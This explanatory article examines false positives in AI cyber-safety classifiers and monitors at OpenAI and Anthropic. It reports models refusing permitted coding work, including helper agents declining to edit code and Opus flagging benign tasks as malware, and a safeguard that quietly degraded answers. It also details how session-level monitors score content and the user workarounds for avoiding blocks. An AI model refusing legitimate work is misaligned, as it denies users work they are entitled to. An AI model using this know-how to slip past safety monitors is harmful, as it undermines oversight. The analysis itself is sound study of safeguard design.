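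### The automatic reviewer and git pushes

Codex also has an automatic reviewer, which people can confuse with the cyber monitor. By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment without network access, partly to keep the agent from leaking data. Exceptions need approval, which the reviewer can grant or deny in the user's place. The cyber monitor looks for people misusing the agent, whereas the reviewer looks for the agent doing something its user wouldn't want.

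In July 2026, this reviewer reportedly mistook ordinary git pushes for data theft. A git push uploads a developer's saved changes to a shared repository, usually on another company's server. Vaughan (2026) links a wave of false positives that month to version 0.144.0 of Codex's command-line tool and reports a rollback within four days. No known release note, repository issue or statement from OpenAI confirms the claim about git pushes.

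A push could understandably be mistaken for theft, because both can send private files to an outside server. The usual command, "git push origin main", doesn't contain the server's address, because "origin" is a nickname stored in the project's settings. To judge the command, the reviewer needs information about who controls the server and whether the user wanted the upload. A classifier given a hex string has the same kind of problem, because the text leaves out the facts needed to judge it.

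OpenAI changed the reviewer's default settings in August, according to Vaughan. Codex now uses the automatic reviewer where it is available and otherwise asks the user.

### Reading the model's activations

OpenAI soon extended the approach beyond coding. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability, which apply in ChatGPT and the API. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a different type of classifier that OpenAI added for Sol and Terra, the two more capable models in a family of three. The third, Luna, uses the two-stage monitor without the new classifier.

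Like Anthropic's probe for Sonnet 4.5, an activation classifier reads the model's internal numbers, called activations. It looks for patterns that suggest the model is about to write something harmful. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train a separate classifier for each one. When the classifier finds such a pattern, the system stops showing the answer to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system then either blocks the answer or continues where it paused, so a false alarm from the classifier may only delay the answer.

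OpenAI also uses activations in the topic stage. For Sol and Terra, a conversation goes to the reasoner if either the activation-based classifier or the older type of topic classifier flags it. This should increase recall, but it will also increase the number of harmless conversations that reach the reasoner.

Using Sol's activations could make the classifier either less or more likely to flag harmless hexadecimal. If Sol recognizes a string of bytes as the start of a PNG file, its activations may give the classifier information that a small separate model would miss. But they may also reflect any association Sol has between hex dumps and exploits. Both possibilities are inferences from the design, and OpenAI has not reported results on either.

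The newer error rates cover less than the old ones because OpenAI doesn't report precision. On another set of difficult examples, the GPT-5.6 system had a recall of 80.6%, meaning it caught that share of the cybersecurity cases it should have caught. Recall was 74.9% for prompts and 79.8% for answers. These figures aren't comparable with those from February because they cover the whole system and come from different examples.

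Checking both the prompt and the answer seems to help less than one might expect. If the two checks made independent mistakes, at least one of them would flag 1 − (0.251 × 0.202), or about 95%, of the cases they should catch. If the overall figure of 80.6% also counts a case as caught when either check flags it, the two checks mostly miss the same cases.

OpenAI says the safeguards on Sol block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than those on earlier models, but it doesn't say how much of this activity was really harmful. If the share of mistaken blocks stayed the same, their number would have grown about tenfold, and a more cautious threshold would normally increase that share. OpenAI acknowledges that the measures can hinder harmless users and promises to reduce this problem. One complaint on Vaughan's list is that the new classifiers made the Codex app "operationally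 unusable" for defensive security work.

Users have more control than they did in February. Codex shows a notice while an extra check runs and offers to retry the request with Luna. OpenAI says this control never switches models silently. If the check ends in a block, the user sees "This content can't be shown".

### GPT-6 Astra and unnecessary refusals

OpenAI kept the two-stage monitor and the activation classifiers for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical", the level above High. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

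In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the tests behind this claim ran on the model alone, without the classifiers used alongside it in deployment. They therefore measure the model's trained refusals across many subjects, and a monitor could still block more requests even if the model itself refuses fewer.

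An overall drop in refusals can hide an increase in one area, as the biology figures show. SecureBio, an outside organization, tested Astra with its safeguards in place and found that it refused 4.7% of harmless biology requests, up from 1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse, up from 66.2%. Cybersecurity may have followed a different pattern, but the general claim about fewer refusals is not enough to show that it did.

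OpenAI's results for defensive security tasks don't suggest that ordinary users have gained much freedom with high-risk dual use. Without special access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 5% for Sol. In *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, its August announcement about access for verified defenders, OpenAI acknowledges that its system-level safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. Its API documentation still describes the API's checks as under calibration. OpenAI also notes that these checks differ from those in Codex, so a request that passes in one product may fail in the other.

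Two users of the same product could paste the same hex dump, ask the same question and get different results, because OpenAI trained Astra with a stricter setting for accounts it considers higher risk. Under that setting, the model refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally accept. If earlier false positives count towards an account's risk rating, one mistake by the monitor could make further refusals more likely.

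The most relevant recent complaints concern reverse engineering. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (VPNLab.io, 2026), which summarizes reporting by 404 Media, says that some people who used Codex to reverse-engineer their own devices received warnings or lost their OpenAI accounts for "cyber abuse". One had been working on Samsung smart televisions. The first reports of bans date from 12 October. Two weeks later, an OpenAI engineer said that OpenAI allows reverse engineering with Codex, that the blocks were "mostly accidental", and that a fix was coming.

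That admission makes this stronger evidence of false positives than users' complaints alone. People who take devices apart often read firmware in hex, but the reports don't show whether the hex contributed to the bans. The monitor could equally have reacted to requests to decompile a program (turn it back into readable code) or to get around a manufacturer's restrictions.

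## Claude Opus 4.7 and blocked coding sessions

In spring 2026, about two months after OpenAI announced its monitor in Codex, Anthropic introduced its own filters against hacking. They drew the most complaints after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), Anthropic admitted that the new model was weaker than Mythos, which it was withholding from the public over safety concerns. Anthropic wanted to test its cyber safeguards on less capable models first, starting with Opus 4.7. It had also tried to selectively weaken that model's hacking skills during training. It said that experience with the safeguards in real use would help it work towards a broad release of models as capable as Mythos.

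People who bought access to Opus 4.7 were therefore also helping to test a filter, and Anthropic could learn from the requests the filter wrongly blocked. The release announcement doesn't give an error rate.

Anthropic's help page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* says the filters block prohibited use and high-risk dual use. Professionals can apply for an exemption for dual-use work through the Cyber Verification Program. Putting firmware on one's own circuit boards, checking one's own server and reading the news belong to neither category, so blocking them is a mistake by Anthropic's standard.

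### Thirty complaints in a month

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, report problems as "issues" in a public repository on GitHub. The Register, a technology news site, went through these issues and counted complaints about wrongful refusals under Anthropic's usage policy. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* and openclaweco's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 Overzealous Safeguards Spark Developer Backlash Over False Positives* both summarize the results, the latter in more detail:

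| Period | Complaints per month |
|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 2 to 3 |
| October and November 2025 | about 5 to 7 |
| December 2025 | fewer |
| January to March 2026 | about 8 |
| April 2026 | more than 30 |

The increase in April is too large to be chance, because a month with 30 complaints would practically never occur if they arrived at random at an average of eight a month. But some of the April complaints may concern older models, since Opus 4.7 was available for only the second half of the month and the blocks had begun earlier. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 6 April that security researchers could no longer continue exploit-development sessions that had worked days before. Claude Code may also have gained users, and news coverage may have encouraged people to report blocks they would otherwise have ignored.

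The count doesn't measure how often the filter was wrong, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many harmless requests it checked. One issue can also cover many blocks, such as issue 48442, which reports more than 40 false positives in four sessions. Many users who are blocked never file an issue.

Not all the complaints concern the cyber filter. SC Media mentions refused prompts in Russian and blocked work in structural biology, which could just as well have set off a filter against biological weapons. rentierdigital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* attributes many of the April refusals to three sentences that Anthropic adds to every file Claude Code reads. Some of Claude Code's helper agents took these sentences as an order not to change the code. They stopped with a polite written report and no error message, so the model itself had refused. rentierdigital puts the number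 of such issues in the hundreds, far more than The Register's 30, which suggests that a count of refusals depends heavily on what it includes.

The model could also check for misuse and refuse work when no filter had intervened. *Claude Code Opus 4.7 keeps checking on malware* reports that Opus began each task with a remark like "Own bug file — not malware." It once refused to work on a program for reading web pages on the grounds that the user was getting around a security measure.

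### Four interrupted jobs

The case closest to hexadecimal involves firmware. *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (2026), a page last updated on 3 June, describes a GitHub issue about blocks during firmware flashing and eFuse provisioning. An eFuse is a tiny fuse in a chip that software can "burn" once to permanently store a key or lock a setting. Manufacturers burn eFuses to turn on secure boot, which makes a chip run only firmware with a valid signature. The page gives "flash the remaining boards" as an example of a harmless instruction that can trigger a block late in such a session.

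Flashing tools commonly take memory addresses in hex, and people often write eFuse keys as long hex strings, so the session probably contained a lot of hex. However, the independent Claude Code user who wrote the page blames security terms such as "secure-boot" and doesn't mention hex. The account is also second-hand, and the user sells a monthly digest about the agent's failures.

The same page describes a system administrator's routine audit. Claude Code ran a command that printed a 17,000-line blocklist, a list of things a system should refuse, such as the addresses of known malicious websites. The session was then blocked. At ten tokens a line, the list would have added 170,000 tokens to the session, none of them typed by the user. This case suggests a more specific trigger than the firmware case, but it doesn't separate the effect of the list's content from that of its length. Printing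 17,000 lines of ordinary place names would have been a useful comparison.

clawdbytes' *Claude Code's Phantom Policy Blocks Are Frustrating Developers* (2026) summarizes a Hacker News thread from 26 April, in which a user wanted to review Firefox settings and restyle the browser. The settings came from arkenfox, a public collection that makes Firefox more private. Claude Code stopped with a usage-policy error when it tried to run the collection's update script with the option "-h", which only prints instructions. clawdbytes suspects that the filter reacted to words like "disabling" and "blocking", but the agent had already been working for four minutes, and something it read earlier could have been responsible.

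The error message in the Firefox case didn't mention cybersecurity. It suggested switching to Claude Sonnet 4, the older model that Anthropic also offered to people blocked by Sonnet 4.5's filter against weapons of mass destruction. The block may therefore not have come from the cyber filter.

Mike Loukides, who writes about technology for the publisher O'Reilly, describes being blocked on a later model, Sonnet 5. He had a Claude "skill", a saved set of instructions, that read about a dozen news sites every day and picked out the important articles. After a couple of months it suddenly failed. The source of the block is clear in this case because the error message said that Sonnet 5's "intentionally broad safeguards" had flagged the request and could sometimes catch legitimate cybersecurity work.

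Loukides asked Claude for the cause. Claude attributed it to the skill's descriptions of three sites, especially the phrase "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting", which Claude had written to describe Hacker News. He replaced the wording, and the skill worked in a new session.

That confirmation is weaker than it appears, because he changed the wording and the session at the same time. He doesn't report trying the old wording in a new Sonnet 5 session. The skill also read fresh articles on every run, including some from the security news site Bleeping Computer, so one day's news could have caused the block. Claude's own explanation adds little, since a model usually has no access to the reasons a separate classifier flagged something. The skill did run on Claude Haiku, and a very similar one ran on GPT-5.6, so at least some providers and models allowed the task.

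### How low-level content enters a session

An ordinary chatbot's input is mostly what its user types, but a coding agent also opens files, runs commands and reads the results, any of which may contain hex the user has never seen. The model retains nothing between requests, so the agent sends the whole conversation again at every step, including old files and command output. If a command prints a hex dump at step 10 of a 200-step session, the dump stays in the input for the remaining 190 steps unless the agent shortens or drops it.

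In the forum threads *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"* and *Request blocked by Anthropic*, staff of the code editor Cursor say that Anthropic's filter looks at the full chat and the codebase, so even a harmless message can lead to a block. "Codebase" can only mean the files that Cursor includes in a request, because the filter has no access to the rest of the user's computer. Cursor stresses that it only passes on Anthropic's decision, so its staff may be describing what they have gathered from complaints.

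In another thread, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, Cursor acknowledges many false positives on legitimate code. It advises users to remove files that deal with logins, cryptography, networking or network protocol parsing. A protocol parser splits the raw bytes of a message into fields, and its code often contains many hex values. The advice fits the idea that low-level content raises the risk of a block, but Cursor gives no test results to support it.

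A session could be blocked because many mildly suspicious items add up, or because a single passage is enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a filter gives a whole session one score, starting at −6, and blocks it at 0. If every mention of secure boot, a key or a memory address adds 0.5, the twelfth mention triggers the block, however innocent it is. A long blocklist that adds 6 would trigger it alone. The difference matters to users because deleting the blocklist would fix the session that contains it, while no single deletion would help much in the other.

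The operator of the page on the firmware case believes the block came from suspicious terms accumulating over the session, and treats the blocklist as an extreme example of this. A single passage is somewhat more likely to be the cause, based on what Cunningham and colleagues published about the filter on Sonnet 4.5. Their probe uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so the effect of scattered terms would fade as the session continued. A long suspicious passage could still push the average over the threshold whenever the system read it. It is uncertain whether the cyber filter on Opus 4.7 has a similar design.

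In either case, the material stays in the session after the block. Loukides found that his original session kept failing after he had corrected the skill, even when he only asked it to save the corrected file to his repository. PiunikaWeb's researchers also had to start new sessions because Claude rejected simple follow-up messages.

Loukides sees some sense in judging a whole conversation, because an attacker can divide an attack into steps that each look innocent. But he objects to a penalty that discards everything the agent has learned about a harmless project. Tim Becker, a researcher quoted by PiunikaWeb, doubts that the filter stops serious attackers, since they can run their own models. But the operators of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign used Claude, so his argument doesn't hold for every serious attacker.

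Users have adapted by giving the agent less to read. The page on the firmware case recommends printing only the first 200 lines of a large security file, or just counting its lines, and discussing secure boot in a separate session from the one that flashes the boards. It also reports that the same work is blocked less often on Sonnet than on Opus. One participant in the main Cursor thread avoids the phrase "reverse engineer". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* says that by November 2026, users were reporting that Opus 5.5 blocked reverse-engineering tasks. Some of those blocks may be deliberate, since Anthropic confirmed new limits.

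### When "hi" is enough

Some users report blocks on messages that contain nothing suspicious. One participant in the main Cursor thread, who was writing a scheduling program for an assembly line, gave up after a block on "hello!". Another repeatedly got the error after writing "Go ahead." In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a user describes blocks on changing a setting from true to false and on writing a "Hello, world!" program.

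A block on a greeting late in a session is consistent with the explanation above, because the filter also checks everything that came before the greeting. Another user was blocked after replying "Go ahead." to a plan Opus had just proposed, in a project that analysed surveillance-camera footage. The user blamed an earlier prompt in the project that used one bias to counteract another, which could have looked like an attempt to make the system biased. Opus continued after the user added a paragraph about the purpose of the work. The person who started the thread replied that their own prompts were too innocuous for any such explanation to help.

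The assembly-line scheduler and another participant's web calculator are harder to explain. But even in a new session, the agent sends its own instructions, descriptions of its tools and any rules saved for the project before the user's first word. To rule out the context, someone would have to type "hi" in a new session in an empty folder with no saved rules, which none of these users describes doing.

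A wave of blocks in June 2026 points more clearly to a fault. *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"* links it to a few versions of Claude Code, roughly 2.1.161 to 2.1.167. Ordinary edits, a git status command and "hi" all triggered blocks, and the author tells readers that their vocabulary is not the cause. The same author's earlier page on firmware had blamed an accumulation of security vocabulary.

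If the blocks came and went with particular versions, the user's content can't fully explain them. An update might have changed the instructions that Claude Code adds to every request, and the filter might have reacted to the new instructions. Anthropic could also have adjusted the filter around the same time. Other products have had similar trouble. Claude Fable 5 had blocks on greetings, and *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026) attributes Codex's rejected git pushes in July to an update.

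One participant in the Cursor thread suspected that Cursor itself was causing the errors, because they seemed to appear when the agent asked a question or opened a file. Context still explains why a session stays blocked after its first false positive, but it doesn't always explain why that first false positive occurred.

### The risk over a whole session

Even a very accurate filter can interrupt many sessions if it runs often enough. Let p be the false-positive rate per check and n the number of checks in a harmless session. If the checks are independent, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

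chance of at least one false block = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1% and n = 200, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%, as in the earlier example of a long Codex session. It would be 2% for 20 checks and 63% for 1,000. A developer who completed twenty 200-check sessions in a month would have a 98% chance of at least one false block. If the service checks both the input and the output of each step, an agent reaches 200 checks in 100 steps.

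Real checks in one session aren't independent, because most of the text is the same each time. If the filter has accepted a file 50 times, it will probably accept it again, and if it has just flagged a file, it will probably flag it again at the next step. The average false-positive rate then says little about how many sessions are affected. Take 500 harmless sessions of 200 checks each, and compare independent mistakes with an extreme alternative, in which one session contains a passage that the filter flags at each of the last 100 checks:

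| | Independent mistakes | One passage flagged every time |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate per check | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| False blocks in 100,000 checks | 100 on average | 100 |
| Sessions with at least one false block | about 91 (18%) | 1 (0.2%) |

In the alternative case, one developer out of 500 can't continue working and the other 499 notice nothing. The blocked developer and the others could all describe their experience accurately in a forum and still disagree completely about how good the filter is. The real pattern is probably between these two cases, with some kinds of work much more exposed than others. If the false-block rate for firmware sessions were 1% per check, and the checks were independent, 87% of 200-check sessions would have at least one false block.

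Issue 48442 fits the clustered pattern better. At a false-block rate of 0.1%, four sessions of 200 checks each would produce 0.8 false blocks on average, but these sessions had more than 40. But the sessions were for unrelated projects, including a web app and a psychology book, so one project's content can't have caused all the blocks. The user's saved instructions could have caused them, if Claude Code loaded those instructions every time, or there could have been a fault in the service.

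In *Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) Usage Policy Violations*, Cursor advises trying again in a new chat because the filter has some randomness. That randomness also makes the checks somewhat more independent of one another, so a successful retry may not help for long if the passage stays in the session. If the filter flagged the passage half the time, independently at each step, a retry would soon succeed, but the chance of completing the next ten steps without another block would be 1 in 1,024.

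Randomness also makes it harder to find the cause. Cursor suggested that the user with more than 160 wrongly encoded files repair 10 to 20 at a time, partly to narrow down what had triggered the block. Repeatedly halving the set would find a single offending file among 160 in at most eight tests, but only if the filter treated the same file the same way every time.

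## Claude Fable 5 and deliberate over-blocking

Anthropic had tried out its anti-hacking filters on Opus 4.7, a model it considered less dangerous than Mythos. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public, with broader and stricter filters. The same day, it gave a small group of cyber defenders Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic warned that Fable 5's safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes block harmless requests. It therefore expected and accepted many of Fable 5's false positives in advance.

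### Four categories of security work

The classifiers on Fable 5 have to tell apart four categories, which Anthropic has published with long lists of examples:

| Category | Some of the examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing or improving ransomware, getting past antivirus software, moving stolen data to an attacker's server, sabotaging a power or water supply | Block |
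| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission), developing exploits, guessing passwords by brute force | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, configuring firewalls, reverse engineering malware, studying for a security certificate | Allow |

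Defenders also use techniques from the first two categories. Anthropic prohibits techniques that help attackers far more than defenders, although it admits that security teams regularly use some of them, such as evading detection. High-risk dual-use techniques are everyday work for professional testers, but Fable 5 blocks them too, until Anthropic has better ways to limit them to people it trusts.

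By this list, Fable 5 is wrong to block a programmer tracing a crash through a hex dump or an analyst reverse engineering malware. Anthropic deliberately chose a setting that makes such mistakes common, and it says that any blocks on benign work are "likely to be false positives as part of the safety margin".

Low-risk dual use is the hardest category for users to predict, because Anthropic considers it mostly defensive and still blocks much of it. Vulnerability searches are especially hard to classify, because they are low-risk only if other widely available models could find the same flaw, and high-risk otherwise. A classifier can hardly determine this before the search is over, which is a reason to block some easy searches along with the hard ones. As other models improve, the same request can also go from high-risk to low-risk.

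These classifiers don't cover some activities that people associate with hacking, such as cheating in games, scraping websites and getting past CAPTCHAs. Separate classifiers block some of these activities.

### The safety margin

The safety margin is the band of requests that the classifiers deliberately block despite only a small chance of harm. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look "very clearly safe" to get through. Earlier models had a margin too, but Anthropic made Fable 5's much larger than in any previous launch. It knew the extra false positives would frustrate users, but accepted them so it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

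Anthropic hasn't published scores or thresholds for Fable 5, so the numbers in this example are invented. The classifier gives each request a score from 0 to 100 and blocks those above the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 70 to 40 widens the margin:

| Request | In fact | Score | Threshold 70 | Threshold 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write ransomware | Harmful | 97 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Build an exploit to attack a bank | Harmful | 88 | Blocked | Blocked |
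| Break into a stranger's mail server, described as the user's own | Harmful | 46 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Check login code for known flaws | Harmless | 64 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Explain what a virus does from its hex dump | Harmless | 58 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Repair a known buffer overflow | Harmless | 51 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Find out why firmware crashes at address 0x4010 | Harmless | 43 | Allowed | Blocked |
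| Configure a firewall | Harmless | 27 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rename a variable | Harmless | 3 | Allowed | Allowed |

The lower threshold catches the disguised break-in, which raises recall from 2/3 to 3/3. It also blocks four of the six harmless requests, so precision falls from 100% to 3/7, or 43%. The trade-off is much worse in real traffic, where harmless requests are far more common. If each harmless row stood for 1,000 requests and each harmful row for one, the lower threshold would block one more attack and 4,000 more harmless requests.

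As with OpenAI's monitor, over-blocking can still be sensible if a missed attack would do enough damage, especially since Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests.

A wide safety margin also makes jailbreaks harder. Suppose a jailbreak lowers the ransomware request's score from 97 to 60. The request would get past a threshold of 70 but not one of 40. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks are minor because they give a user access to the safety margin, where requests are very unlikely to be harmful, but not to the dangerous tasks beyond it.

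Fable 5 resisted attacks better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in an internal test reported in SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. An automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a hacking task and could rewind whenever a filter blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic says most of the tasks were simple and unlike real attacks. The test also can't show how much of the improvement came from the wider margin, because Fable 5 had new classifiers as well.

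### Suspension and a stricter return

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went online, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on it. CyberScoop reports that claims by Amazon and another security researcher to have jailbroken the model alarmed officials. The controls required Anthropic to block foreign nationals' access. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

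Anthropic judged the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found to be minor. In its own tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things without the bypass. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks it in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier catches other attacks. The tradeoff is that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how much more often.

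By Anthropic's own account, the new classifier prevented little real danger and caused more false positives in work the company calls benign. That is a poor tradeoff for the filter alone, but it is easier to understand if the alternative was to keep the whole model offline, and Anthropic did develop the classifier in close cooperation with the government while the controls were in force.

It was also the opposite of what Anthropic had told users to expect. In a June statement from its developer account, Anthropic said it was tuning its cyber and biology classifiers to trigger less often on harmless requests. In the same statement, reproduced in the Hacker News thread *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, it asked users to report mistakes through a feedback command in Claude Code, the thumbs-down button in the apps or an appeal form for the API.

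Complaints resumed within days of the model's return. On 4 July, Antipov (2026) wrote on a Russian security news site that the updated model was blocking programmers' requests even when there was no real threat (*Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру. «Восставшая из пепла» Claude Fable 5 разочаровала пользователей*).

### Whether keywords set it off

Security researchers had complained since the launch that Fable 5 blocked almost any request that sounded related to their field. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research in IBM's X-Force team, as saying that the model rejects anything even "tangentially cyber related", such as reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, an industry veteran, said that it blocked him for asking it to "write secure code".

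Anthropic's list of benign uses includes secure coding and fixing flaws that someone has already identified. Opus 4.8 had left security holes in the code of espeed, a Hacker News commenter, and Fable 5 found more of them. When espeed asked Fable 5 to repair them, the safeguards kept flagging the session and passing the work to Opus 4.8.

These accounts show that the filter blocked benign work, but none establishes that a keyword was the cause. The notice espeed received said something in the session had triggered the safeguards, and the session presumably contained detailed descriptions of the holes. Palmiotti's blog post may have described an exploit, and the classifiers check everything Fable 5 reads.

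Other early users complained more mildly. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" and hoped that Anthropic would tune them over time. He had joined Anthropic the month before, so he wasn't a neutral observer. The software engineer Addy Osmani thought the safeguards had a reasonable purpose but were imprecise. One of his examples was a statistics calculator for clinical-trial data, which suggests that it triggered the biology classifier rather than the hacking one.

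The best outside evidence on keywords comes from a user's test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. It used Claude Code to send 120 multiple-choice MMLU questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. Each question had its own session and an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. A script counted the errors that mentioned Anthropic's usage policy, so nobody had to judge what counted as a refusal.

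| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| Total | 43 of 120 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions under the same conditions. The test used Claude Code 2.1.161, one of the versions a user had linked to June's wave of blocks on greetings and simple edits. Since Opus 4.8 was not blocked, this version did not cause blocks by itself.

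The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes. If words alone could also trigger the cyber classifier, it should have flagged at least some of the computer-security questions, which almost certainly contained security terms. It flagged none, which is evidence against both a simple keyword filter and a filter that blocks the whole topic.

Fifteen questions are too few to show that the false-positive rate on such questions is low. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no blocks in 15 independent questions is (1 − p)¹⁵. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

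p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

The classifier could therefore block up to about 18% of questions like these, and a test of this size would still have a 5% chance of finding no blocked questions.

The test also contained none of the code or hexadecimal a programmer would paste. Fable 5 only had to reply with a letter, so a classifier that checks its answers had almost no text to check. Coding work involves much more text in both the prompts and the answers.

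The complaints and the test are compatible if the classifier responds mainly to security tasks. "Write secure code" is a request to do security work, while an exam question only tests knowledge of it. The filter has the same two stages as the one on Sonnet 4.5. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company weighted the training examples towards long agent tasks because those make widespread abuse possible. A classifier trained this way might well flag a coding session more readily than a quiz. This is an inference, which could be tested by putting the same security terms into exam questions and coding tasks.

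### 36% of questions and under 5% of sessions

The test's overall false-positive rate of 36% measures something different from the figure Anthropic gave at launch, when it said the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions. The 36% depends on the choice of subjects. Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 60 questions on biology, chemistry and medicine (72%) and none of the other 60, so a test with only mathematics questions would have produced a rate of 0%.

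Anthropic's figure is the share of sessions in which any classifier sent a request to the fallback model. Fable 5 had classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). The figure therefore isn't specific to hacking. It also isn't a false-positive rate, because Anthropic counted every fallback, including justified ones. It comes from early data, before the July classifier began to flag more coding and debugging.

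This figure also isn't comparable with rates per request, because blocks add up over a session. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.05% per request for the filter on Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, about 4.9% of sessions with 100 independent requests would have at least one block.

At launch, another safeguard weakened Fable 5's answers on frontier AI development without telling the user or switching models, so it would not have appeared in the count of fallbacks. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman reports that after protests, the company apologized and agreed to make these interventions visible. Users had received a notice about cyber blocks from the start.

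### Retuning the biology filter

Anthropic narrowed the safeguards for biology first. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, which explains the giraffe question. On 7 August it replaced the classifier with one that, in its testing, reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It then retrained the classifier on new data created from the revised rules, and confirmed that it would still generally trigger on harmful requests and on dual-use research. Everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now mostly get through. Requests about virology, toxicology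 and molecular design still fall back to another model, which is now Claude Opus 5.

Retraining can unblock harmless requests without letting more attacks through. In the invented table above, raising the threshold back to 70 would unblock the four harmless requests but also let the disguised break-in through. If retraining instead lowered the four harmless scores to below 40 and left the break-in at 46, the current threshold would block all three attacks and nothing else. Real classifiers never separate requests so neatly, but Anthropic describes this kind of improvement when it says the new classifier is better at telling benign from dual-use requests.

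The cut in false positives may differ from the 85% cut in fallbacks. Suppose that 10 of every 100 fallbacks before the update were justified, and that the new classifier kept all 10. Of the 15 fallbacks that remained, 5 would be false positives, compared with 90 before, a drop of 94%. If the new classifier also missed some requests it should have caught, false positives would have fallen by less than 94%. Anthropic doesn't publish how many fallbacks were justified. Repeating the 120-question test would be a useful check, since 32 of the 43 blocks were on ordinary school and college subjects other than virology.

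This success may be hard to repeat with hacking-related content. A filter that blocks questions about giraffes can be loosened to allow a lot of obviously harmless material. The cyber classifier already allowed exam questions, and its reported mistakes involved work such as fixing security holes, which is closer to what it is meant to block.

### Source code and compiled programs

Anthropic loosened the cyber safeguards on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. News reports differ on what the 60% reduction measures. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) says that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes a 60% reduction in false positives. On the blog of the software company Waxell, Logan Kelly quotes Anthropic as saying that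 Claude Code users can expect "an average of around 60% fewer interventions per session" than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5.

Some interventions were justified blocks that disappeared because Anthropic changed its rules. Fable 5 was supposed to block searches for vulnerabilities in source code when they might find flaws that other models would miss. Fable 5.1 allows all users to run such searches, as Opus 5 already did, so users can now get help with them even if the classifier is no more accurate than before.

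The baseline for the reduction also matters. If it is the July classifier, part of the reduction only reverses the increase that classifier caused. For example, if there were 100 interventions at launch and 150 in July, a 60% cut would leave 60, which is 40% fewer than at launch. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, so the update did more than reverse July's increase.

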